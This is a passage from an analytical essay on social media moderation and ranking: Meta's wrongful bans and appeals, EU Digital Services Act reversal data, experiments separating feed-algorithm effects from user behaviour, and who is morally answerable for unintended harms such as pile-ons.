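Someone who loses an account can also lose photographs, friends and an income. More than 500 people told the BBC in 2025 that Instagram or Facebook had banned them by mistake, and many said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. A petition about such bans had over 36,000 signatures. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a former teacher from London, whom it calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May under the child exploitation policy. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands a human moderator then confirmed the ban. At the end of July Instagram apologised and restored his account. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Instagram banned him again.

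People who write to a broadcaster are not a random sample, so their reports cannot show how common wrongful bans were. Meta acknowledged that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. It also restored several individual accounts after the BBC raised their cases, which is better evidence of a mistake than the owner's word. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If only 2% of those removals had been wrong, 12,700 accounts would have been removed on a false accusation.

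The complaints continued in 2026. In March, Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its fraud rules. She and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and allowed no further review, Constantin writes. Also in March, the company announced that AI would take over more decisions about accounts and appeals, and it later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. A new petition asking for human review of appeals passed 60,000 signatures.

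Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts answered that the company's new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new tools. But the new tools would still make 87 mistakes for every 100 that staff would make. A better classifier would also not have helped Athenia Rodney. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the software may have classified the posts correctly while Meta punished the wrong person.

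In June 2026 the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time. Meta had chosen the case, and the Board upheld the ban because the account had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The ruling therefore does not help estimate how many bans are wrong. But *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) also describes more than 750 public comments, largely from users who did not understand their own bans or thought the reason was false. The Board has no power to hear their appeals. It criticised Instagram for having no penalty between losing the right to broadcast live and losing the account permanently. This gap makes a mistaken judgement about an account more damaging than it needs to be.

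Critics see political bias in some of the bans. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, October 2026) reports that a Berlin podcast about queer and migrant life and a Hamburg arts platform lost their Instagram accounts without being given a specific reason and could not appeal successfully. Ten days before that report, Instagram suspended the No Kings coalition's account for about 90 minutes during its national protests. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesman who said that posting, sharing or commenting very often can trigger automated systems. According to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026), Meta later said more specifically that a tool linked to Anthropic's Claude had been reading posts and hashtags at about four times human speed.

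A detector of robotic behaviour could make that error even if it used no political information, and an account is most likely to be unusually busy on the day its owner most needs it. Journalists who cover progressive groups will hear mainly about those groups' bans, so supporting the critics' suspicion would require a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison of wrongful bans among equally active accounts on the left and the right.

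### Appeals and reversals in the European Union

The best official data come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. In the act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a private analysis of the platforms' official reports, finds that in the second half of 2025 very large platforms, including online marketplaces, fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcome they disclosed. TikTok reversed 46% and YouTube under 10%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, receive more weak appeals or review them less carefully, and the figures do not separate these explanations.

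A 39% reversal rate on appeals can be much higher than the share of removals that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are mistakes. If 60% of the wronged authors appeal and 10% of the others do, the platform receives 60 good appeals and 90 bad ones. It would reverse 40% of appeals even though only 10% of its removals were wrong. Meta's estimate of its precision can therefore be roughly right even though so many appeals succeed. In this example, 40 wrongly removed posts also stay down because their authors don't appeal.

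Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 such disputes decided in the same half-year, but many of these losses were probably defaults, issued because the platform did not supply the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions by one of these bodies between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Platforms lost 88% of cases overall, and 59% of those in which the Centre could review the content.

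| Disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|
| Platform had removed a post | 52% of nearly 600 |
| Platform had suspended an account | 35% of fewer than 150 |
| Platform had left up a reported post | 63% of more than 2,100 |

In these disputes, platforms failed to enforce their own rules at least as often as they enforced them wrongly. The row on suspensions has the weakest evidence, because platforms supplied the content for only a few of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts that the Centre had received. The Centre's decisions are also not binding.

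The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* should in principle show how many of these decisions software makes alone. Over six months in 2026, platforms sent it 3.8 billion decisions, including marketplace decisions about products, and 43% of the total were listed as fully automated. That share is only a rough guide. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found inconsistent or incomplete data from all eight of the largest social media platforms. They also cite earlier studies in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in other documents but described their actions in the database as not fully automated.

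### Four causes of removals that people think wrong

Classifier error is the most familiar cause of erroneous removals. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and it removed thousands of videos of the war in Syria, including some that activists had kept as evidence of war crimes. YouTube's rules made exceptions for documentary footage, but footage of a bombing looks much the same whether a militant or a witness uploads it. YouTube restored many of the videos after complaints, but an appeal does little for an uploader who has died or lost access to the account.

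Software can also repeat a human error. In 2022 the Oversight Board ruled on a cartoon about police violence that Meta had removed from a Colombian user's page. Staff had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, and the software then deleted posts that matched the cartoon. Of 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

Each of these removals was misaligned with the designers' aim of deleting only posts that broke the rules. But if staff had weighed the overall number of such removals against missed violations and accepted it, that number was not misaligned in the same way. After about 210 successful appeals over one cartoon, this trade-off could no longer justify removing the cartoon, because deleting its entry would have taken Meta almost no effort and let no violation through.

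Some rules are themselves too broad. Schneider (2025) reports in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta changed its guidelines in July 2025 so that it could disable an account for liking or saving content that exploits children. The guidelines had previously mentioned only restrictions on certain features. Most people would want Meta to act against those who collect such material, but some users who wrote to the Oversight Board said Meta had banned them for interacting with content that it had itself allowed on its platforms. If that is true, the software may have applied the rule correctly. Such a ban is not an erroneous removal, because the user did break the rule as written, and better software would only enforce that rule more thoroughly. The ban matches what Meta asked for but may still defeat the rule's purpose, which makes it closer to specification gaming than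 a classifier's error is.

Users can also cause removals by reporting posts they know to be harmless, sometimes in large, coordinated numbers. This is misuse, because the people who sent the reports intended the removal, while the designers of the report button wanted honest information about violations. The scale of the problem is unclear. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, very large platforms suspended 1.65 million users or accounts in the second half of 2025 for repeatedly making baseless complaints about moderation, more than nine-tenths of them at YouTube, but carried out only 438 suspensions for baseless notices against other people's content. False reporting may be rare, or platforms may seldom detect or punish it. False reports have mattered more since January 2025, because Meta now waits for a report before acting on less serious violations, which gives reports more influence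 over what it examines.

The remaining cause is legal pressure. A company that faces a fine for leaving up an illegal post, but none for deleting a legal one, has a reason to delete doubtful cases. The law in effect raises M in the formula above without changing W, so the threshold falls. These deletions are choices rather than signs of misalignment with the company, because they serve its aim of avoiding fines. They may still be misaligned with its users and with a stated aim of giving people a voice.

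It is hard to measure how often this happens. In the first half of 2024 Meta blocked 148 million items under local laws, nearly all of them gambling content in Indonesia, where it had to restrict such content automatically. In the second half of 2025 it blocked a little over 27 million items worldwide. These numbers show how strongly one country's law can affect automated removal, but the blocked items may have been illegal there. The European Commission found that platforms in the European Union based 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms and conditions. Legal pressure may still have influenced those decisions, because a company can write its rules broadly enough to avoid breaking the law.

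### How moderation differs from ranking

In moderation, the encoded objective is agreement with reviewers' labels, which is close to the stated aim of enforcing the rules. If the rules were good, a model that agreed perfectly with careful reviewers would do nearly everything the company says it wants, so greater accuracy makes moderation better. Greater accuracy can make an engagement ranking worse, and a feed that predicted every reply perfectly would still promote insults.

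Calling erroneous removals a problem of misaligned objectives therefore leads engineers to the wrong remedy in most cases. Engineers need better labels and more context, and executives need to decide how much to spend on accuracy.

The mistakes that remain at a well-chosen threshold are easier to defend than the way companies handle them afterwards. Telling a banned user which post broke which rule, or giving the disputed content to an independent reviewer, does not leave any more violent content online, although telling users may help some offenders evade detection. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). A year later Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guaranteed that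 a person would check an appeal against a ban, and Meta did not answer that question. Meta says it is committed to making fewer mistakes, and its published error rates have improved. But it has restored some accounts within hours of a journalist's email, so it could evidently have corrected those bans sooner. Wrongful bans that last for months because nobody looks at the appeal are a tolerated outcome. They result from a decision about staff and money, which changing the classifier's objective would not reverse.

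## Separating the effect of design from the effect of users

When Meta's software deletes a harmless account, the company can trace the mistake to its own system. The cause of a feed full of quarrels is harder to trace, because users wrote the posts and replies and the software selected which ones to show. To separate the two influences, researchers have to ask what would have happened if the algorithm or the users had been different.

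Causal attribution means estimating how much of an outcome would not have happened if one factor had been different. A simple count can be far from the answer. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes how analysts counted clicks on recommendations and credited them with roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue. But a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. The recommendation caused the visit to the hat's page only if the shopper would not otherwise have made it, so the counts probably overstate the effect. Similarly, a user who sees ten angry posts in a ranked feed might have seen eight of them in any feed.

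### What to compare a feed with

"Without the algorithm" can mean a newest-first feed of posts from followed accounts, a random selection of posts from the whole platform, or no account at all. Suppose 12 in every 100 posts in a ranked feed are hostile, compared with 9 in the newest-first feed and 4 in the random selection. Ranking then adds 3 hostile posts per 100 compared with the newest-first feed and 8 compared with the random selection. Compared with having no account, the platform adds all 12, minus any hostility the person would have met elsewhere in the time saved.

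A chronological feed is also a design, and it gives more space to people who post often. On X, the chronological "Following" feed also leaves out the strangers' posts that "For You" includes. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the two feeds and notes that its figures therefore measure the full effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone. The same caution applies to Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranked feed had angrier posts than a chronological one.

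One of the studies that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election also used having no account as the baseline. Some members of a sample of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote, according to Tech Policy Press. Gauthier and colleagues write that deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Donald Trump, but the result missed the researchers' preset threshold for significance. Deactivating an account removes friends' news, groups and advertisements along with the ranking. The comparison is therefore useful to someone deciding whether to leave Facebook, but it can't tell a regulator what effect requiring a chronological feed would have.

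### Two causes of one rise in hostility

Even with an agreed baseline, there may be no single correct way to divide an outcome between design and users. Suppose researchers could count hostile replies per thousand on a platform under every combination of ranking and user behaviour, and got the following results, which are invented for illustration.

| | Calm users | Hostile users |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ranking | 10 | 20 |
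| Engagement ranking | 12 | 50 |

Hostile users and engagement ranking together raise hostile replies from 10 to 50 per thousand, but how much of that increase an analyst attributes to each depends on which the analyst introduces first. If the ranking comes first, hostile replies rise from 10 to 12, so the analyst attributes 2 of the additional 40 to the ranking and the other 38 to the users. If the hostile users come first, hostile replies rise from 10 to 20, then to 50 after the analyst adds the ranking, so the analyst attributes 10 to the users and 30 to the ranking.

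The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to settle such cases in 1953, when he was studying how partners should share what they earn together. His method averages each factor's contribution over every possible order:

Ranking: ½ × [(12 − 10) + (50 − 20)] = 16

Users: ½ × [(20 − 10) + (50 − 12)] = 24

The shares add up to 40, and the method treats both factors alike, but ranking's share of 16 is not the effect of any change the company could make. Ranking alone adds 2 replies, and hostile users alone add 10. The other 28 appear only when both are present, and the method gives half of them to each factor.

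The answer also depends on how the analyst lists the factors. If the analyst counts people who start quarrels and people who join them as separate factors, and neither group adds anything unless the other is hostile too, the ranking's share of the same 40 replies falls from 16 to about 11.3. A company could therefore reduce the share attributed to its ranking by listing more kinds of user.

No experiment can remove this ambiguity, because the table already contains everything a perfect experiment could measure. Asking how many of the 28 replies are due to the ranking is like asking how much of a grass fire came from the match and how much from the drought. Experiments can still show what would happen if only the ranking or only the users changed. If the company switched to neutral ranking today and its users stayed hostile, there would be 30 fewer hostile replies per thousand. If the users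 became calm and the ranking stayed, there would be 38 fewer. A critic can therefore truthfully say that changing the ranking would undo three-quarters of the rise, and the company can truthfully say that calmer users would undo 95% of it without refuting the critic.

Design and users are also less separate than the table suggests. Brady and colleagues found that people who get likes for expressing outrage learn to express more of it, so some hostile users might have been calm if they had spent years on a different feed. The ranking model, in turn, learned from those users' clicks. An experiment that lasts a few weeks starts with users and a model that have already influenced each other.

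### Turning off Facebook's ranking

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a feed with the newest posts first or the usual ranking from late September to late December 2020. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and, according to Tech Policy Press, more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half.

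The researchers found no significant effect on participants' issue polarization (how far apart their positions are) or affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other). In related experiments on Facebook, researchers removed reshared posts or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and again found no measurable change in polarization.

This is good evidence that a chronological feed would not have calmed American politics within three months. It is weaker evidence of what ranking had contributed by then, because participants had used ranked feeds for years and their friends still did. A post that ranking had shown to a friend could therefore reach a participant's chronological feed when the friend reshared it.

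The ranking also changed during the study. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused all of that fall, and it applied throughout the experiment, the share in the ranked feed would have been only about 22% lower without them. This is a rough calculation, because the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently and the periods do not match exactly.

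The emergency changes are also evidence of what design can do. Meta seems to have cut the share of untrustworthy news substantially within weeks, with the same users. Bagchi and colleagues write that, according to some employees, the company later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. If so, the company tolerated any untrustworthy news that returned as a result.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

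In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested the effect of switching between the chronological and ranked feeds on X, in both directions. Of the 4,965 users who finished the seven-week experiment, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. Within each group, the researchers randomly chose who would switch. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between users who switched and those who stayed.

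| Share of users who | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Considered investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the differences in the right-hand column is statistically significant, although that group was three times as large. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

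The accounts that people follow help to explain the asymmetry. Users who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts the ranking had promoted. They kept following those accounts, and a chronological feed shows posts from every account its user follows. At the end of the experiment, the researchers worked out what each person would see in a chronological feed. Conservative accounts supplied about 24% of the posts for people who had moved to the ranked feed and about 15% for people who had stayed on the chronological one, a difference of 9 percentage points.

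Someone who turns the ranking off therefore does not get the feed they would have had if it had never been on. The Facebook experiment measured what happens when people used to a ranked feed lose it. It found no effect, but the ranking could still have influenced them earlier, as Gauthier and colleagues argue. No one has yet tested whether accounts followed on Facebook preserve the ranking's influence in the same way.

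The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the users who were on each feed to begin with. The ranked feed is X's default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated than the others, and more of them used X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out others, such as a stronger wish for control among the chronological-feed users. The data on followed accounts also came from only 556 of those users. To test this explanation, researchers could give randomly chosen new users a ranked feed for some months, then switch it off and compare them with new users who had never had one.

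The effects are modest. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra wrote that the study shows an incremental influence on specific attitudes, not massive manipulation. People who switched the ranking on became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index combining all the questions about policy and current news.

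### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can also leave most of a ranking in place and change one thing it promotes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model, which checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four.

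The extension changed nothing for three days, then spent seven days pushing hostile posts far down the feed for one randomly chosen group, which saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts, and participants saw 23% more of them. Each figure in the table is a difference from the relevant control group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
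|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the changes in warmth to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. They measured warmth the day after the experiment, so they cannot say how long the change lasted. The effects on emotions had already faded by then. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

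The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. It does not show that X's own ranking had made those feelings colder, because the control groups kept that ranking. Hostile posts did not get more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts got more than posts on other subjects. A ranking based on engagement might therefore spread hostile posts mainly because they are political.

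This may also explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization. Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes how much hostility users see much less than removing nine-tenths of it does. In Milli and colleagues' audit, for example, hostile political tweets were only moderately more common in the ranked feed.

A larger experiment found an effect in the same direction as Piccardi's. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 Americans over six months around the 2024 election. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out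 of 100. A broader index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit.

The estimates for all five rankings pointed towards less polarization, but only the two just described each had a significant effect on their own. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The final survey had only 3,739 responses, though people who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. The small effects may understate what the rankings could do, because the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

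### When everyone's feed changes

An experiment on a few thousand people does not change anyone else's feed. Stray and colleagues say they cannot estimate what would happen if a platform applied one of their rankings to all its users. They expect the effect would be larger than in the experiment, because less polarized people share less polarizing material and because politicians and other creators would adapt to the new incentives. Political parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had pushed them towards harsher posts, which supports the point about incentives. But creators can also find unexpected ways to score well under a new ranking, so the full effect could be smaller or different.

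Simulation is one way to study such effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines which posts each user sees, based on what similar users retweeted and how often each politician or outlet posted. The other sets the chance that users retweet a post they see, based on their behaviour in the previous month. In 54 of 55 months, the model described users' retweets better than assuming that they would repeat the month before. The exception was March 2020, when Italy entered lockdown.

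The researchers then changed one part at a time. To represent better-informed users, they lowered the chance of retweeting untrustworthy sources by amounts taken from experiments with educational videos and with prompts to think about accuracy. To represent a different design, they replaced the ranking with a chronological feed.

| Change applied to all users | Retweets per user each month | Separation of audiences |
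|---|---|---|
| Videos about manipulation techniques | −1.6 | Almost unchanged |
| Prompts about accuracy | −0.3 | Almost unchanged |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | Lower in every simulation |

Separation here means how far politicians and outlets fall into clusters with few followers in common. Even when only one user in ten had the chronological feed, separation fell in 86% of simulations. An experiment that surveys individuals would not detect this drop, because separation is a property of the whole network.

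Pisani and colleagues conclude that, for the interventions they studied, changing what people see affects the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond. This does not show that design matters more than users in general, because the interventions differed in size. The chronological feed replaced the ranking for every source, whereas the prompts reduced sharing by about 10%, and only for untrustworthy sources. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the contrast. Their simulated users also never retweet anyone they did not retweet the month before, so the model leaves out the new follows that seem to have mattered in the experiment on X.

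### Bots on YouTube

Some of the best-known evidence that users matter comes from YouTube. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested critics' claim that the site's recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos. They used the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched a lot of far-right content.

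Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from each person's viewing history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. Of the other three, one chose the top recommendation beside each video, one chose randomly from the same list, and one chose randomly from the homepage recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

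In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the recommendations beside the video, though a few remained on the homepage longer. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences and that, if anything, the recommendations make it more moderate.

This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube carried passive viewers to ever more extreme videos in the early 2020s. But all four accounts had the same recommender and differed only in how their videos were chosen, so the experiment did not compare YouTube with a version that had no recommendations. Like a comparison of the two kinds of user under engagement ranking in the table of hostile replies, it measures what the users add.

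The real people's choices also depended partly on the software. YouTube may have recommended some of the videos they watched, and years of recommendations may have shaped their tastes. Recommendations cannot change a bot's tastes, because it has none. YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019 and said that this had reduced viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The moderate suggestions that the bots received in 2023 may therefore result partly from a design decision.

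Experiments with human viewers have not found large effects so far. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on YouTube which found, according to its title, that short-term exposure to "filter-bubble" recommendations "has limited polarization effects". They caution that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones.

### Hostility without engagement ranking

Researchers can also estimate what users contribute by studying platforms that never had engagement ranking. Michele Avalle, Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues compared conversations on eight platforms over 34 years in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, published in *Nature* in 2024. The oldest platform was Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. On both old and new platforms, longer conversations contained more toxic comments, and toxic comments did not always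 drive people away.

Hostile arguments can evidently occur without an engagement ranking. But platforms with the same relationship between conversation length and toxicity can still differ greatly in overall hostility. A ranking could make more conversations long, or show the worst of them to more people, without changing that relationship.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, argue that the main problems of social media may arise without recommendation algorithms. They simulated a small platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a personality based on an American election survey. The users could write posts, repost others' posts and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, about 92% of follows between users with a party affiliation were between members of the same party. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and strongly partisan users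 had slightly more influence than moderate ones.

The simulation used a simple form of engagement ranking, although the paper describes these results as arising "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". Each simulated timeline contained ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers, and the software chose the strangers' posts from those with the most reposts. The chronological version, which showed strangers' newest posts instead, gives a better idea of what happens without engagement ranking. The table compares the two versions using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything.

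| | Base model | Chronological version |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts (Gini) | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |

In this simulation, much of the inequality therefore depended on the ranking, which kept showing people posts that were already popular. The division between parties did not depend on the ranking, because users in the chronological version still mostly followed their own side. The link between extreme views and influence became stronger without the ranking, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more among ordinary ones.

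Real people may not behave the same way. A language model asked to play a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate the person's partisanship, which would also exaggerate the division between the parties. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other language models, but those models could share the same bias. They call their findings a starting point and acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against real data. But their finding that no single change to the feed solves everything fits the small effects Stray and colleagues measured on real people.

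### Whether X's political tilt shows intent

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts in 2023, when Elon Musk owned the company. Musk publicly endorsed Trump the following year, but any wish to favour his own side cannot be the whole explanation for the ranking's tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that the ranked feed Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. That study doesn't show whether the tilt grew after he took over.

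Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that X's ranking promotes highly engaging political content, which in this setting happened to be more conservative, and that the same kind of ranking might favour other political views in another country. On average, posts in X's ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

Other details of the 2023 feeds fit his explanation. The ranked feed contained more posts from both liberal and conservative activists, with increases of about 3 percentage points each. It contained fewer posts from news organisations, and conservative and liberal outlets lost similar shares of their presence. A ranking designed purely to help conservatives would be unlikely to promote liberal activists and demote conservative news. However, a ranking designed mainly for engagement, with a small political preference added, might look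 much the same from outside.

Under Duff's test, X intended the tilt if its staff or owner would have counted the ranking as a failure, at least in part, had the tilt disappeared and engagement stayed the same. Experiments on users can't establish this, but internal records might, if they show what staff knew about the tilt and which versions of the ranking they rejected. If staff measured the tilt and could have reduced it but didn't, X tolerated it, whereas turning down an equally engaging version because it was less conservative would show that X intended it.

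## Who answers for an unintended outcome

Answering for an outcome means owing other people an explanation, and perhaps compensation or a change of conduct. A person can help cause an outcome without having to answer for it. Someone who reshares a clumsy joke because they find it funny may bring it to the stranger who starts a pile-on, but few people would ask them to apologise. An executive who never touched the ranking software may have to answer for the same pile-on if safety staff had reported earlier ones and the executive did nothing. Experiments on feeds cannot settle who is answerable, because they do not measure what each person knew or could have done.

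### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Companies have the same problem. For Facebook's 2018 ranking change, researchers surveyed users, data scientists turned the answers into ranking points, managers chose the goal, and Mark Zuckerberg announced it. None of them alone filled the feed with arguments, and each could blame someone else.

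Thompson preferred to assign blame by asking what each person contributed and whether they had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Officials who did not know about a harm may still be at fault for failing to find out, and it is no excuse that somebody else would have done the same. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had no way of knowing what subordinates did. He also rejected blaming everyone in the organisation equally, because that treats an employee who objected like the manager who overruled them.

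Blame of this kind doesn't have to add up to 100%. Two executives who each ignored the same warning can both be fully to blame. If the company is an agent, it can also answer for the outcome, by paying or by changing its procedures, but that does not excuse the people who made its decisions.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias started from the traditional view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine usually can. But a learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters in use, so after a while neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. It seems unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that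 nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

A ranking model that retrains on its users' clicks fits Matthias's description fairly well. But even if staff cannot predict which joke will set off the next pile-on, they know that one will, much as the owner of an unleashed dog knows that dogs bite. They also choose what the model predicts, how often to check its effects and whether to keep using it. The responsibility gap he describes may exist when a new kind of harm first occurs, but it is much harder to claim once that kind of harm has happened repeatedly.

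### Carelessness, warnings and profit

One reply to Matthias is that people can be answerable for carelessness even if they foresaw nothing. Lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which the American judge Learned Hand considered whether its owner should have kept someone on board. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a platform could warn people who are about to write to a stranger that 2,000 others already have. The warning would cost $300,000 a year and prevent an average of 50 severe pile-ons, each doing $20,000 worth of harm. The expected saving is $1 million, so leaving out the warning is negligent. Delaying every reply on the platform might prevent the same pile-ons, but if it cost $5 million,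 the formula would not require it.

These figures are invented. Real ones would be hard to find, because nobody has measured how many pile-ons a warning prevents, and courts struggle to value distress in money. The formula's advantage is that it depends on what a careful company would have found out, so a company that never looked into the matter cannot use its ignorance as a defence.

People are more clearly at fault for a tolerated outcome, where they receive a credible warning, have the power to reduce the harm and do nothing. However, holding companies answerable only for what they knew gives executives a reason to commission less research, since the findings could become evidence against the company. The negligence standard reduces this incentive because it also covers what the company should have known.

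A third reply is that those who profit from a risky activity should pay for the harm it does, whether or not they were at fault. The law already makes manufacturers pay for many injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. Such a rule would close Matthias's gap for compensation, since the victim would not have to show that anyone foresaw the harm. It cannot justify blame or punishment, though. It also needs a limit, because a florist who advertises on Instagram profits from the feed too.

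### Designers, executives, users and advertisers

Nobody had warned the designers of the retweet button about mobs in 2009, so if they were at fault, it was for being careless and seldom asking what people would share. Engineers who learn of a harm later often lack the authority to change the product, but they can still be expected to report it, as Facebook's researchers did in 2018. The engineer who told Chris Wetherell that they didn't need to think about mob attacks has a weaker excuse.

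Executives usually have the most to answer for, because they receive the warnings, control the remedies and are paid out of the revenue. By 2020 Zuckerberg had seen test results and declined to extend a remedy if doing so would materially lower the company's preferred score. Executives who have good reasons for not addressing a harm should be able to state them and show that they considered the alternatives.

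Users who join a mob are responsible for what they write, but hardly for the size of a crowd they did not know about. Users with large followings have reason to expect a mob if their earlier posts brought mobs to other people.

Advertisers pay for the attention that ranking produces, but they don't choose the weights and can't tell which quarrels their money supported. A single advertiser has little influence. Even when more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in July 2020 to protest hate speech, the company's revenue still grew that quarter. Under the argument from profit, advertisers would have to contribute something, but on the other two grounds they are much less responsible than executives.

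### Section 230 and the Los Angeles verdict

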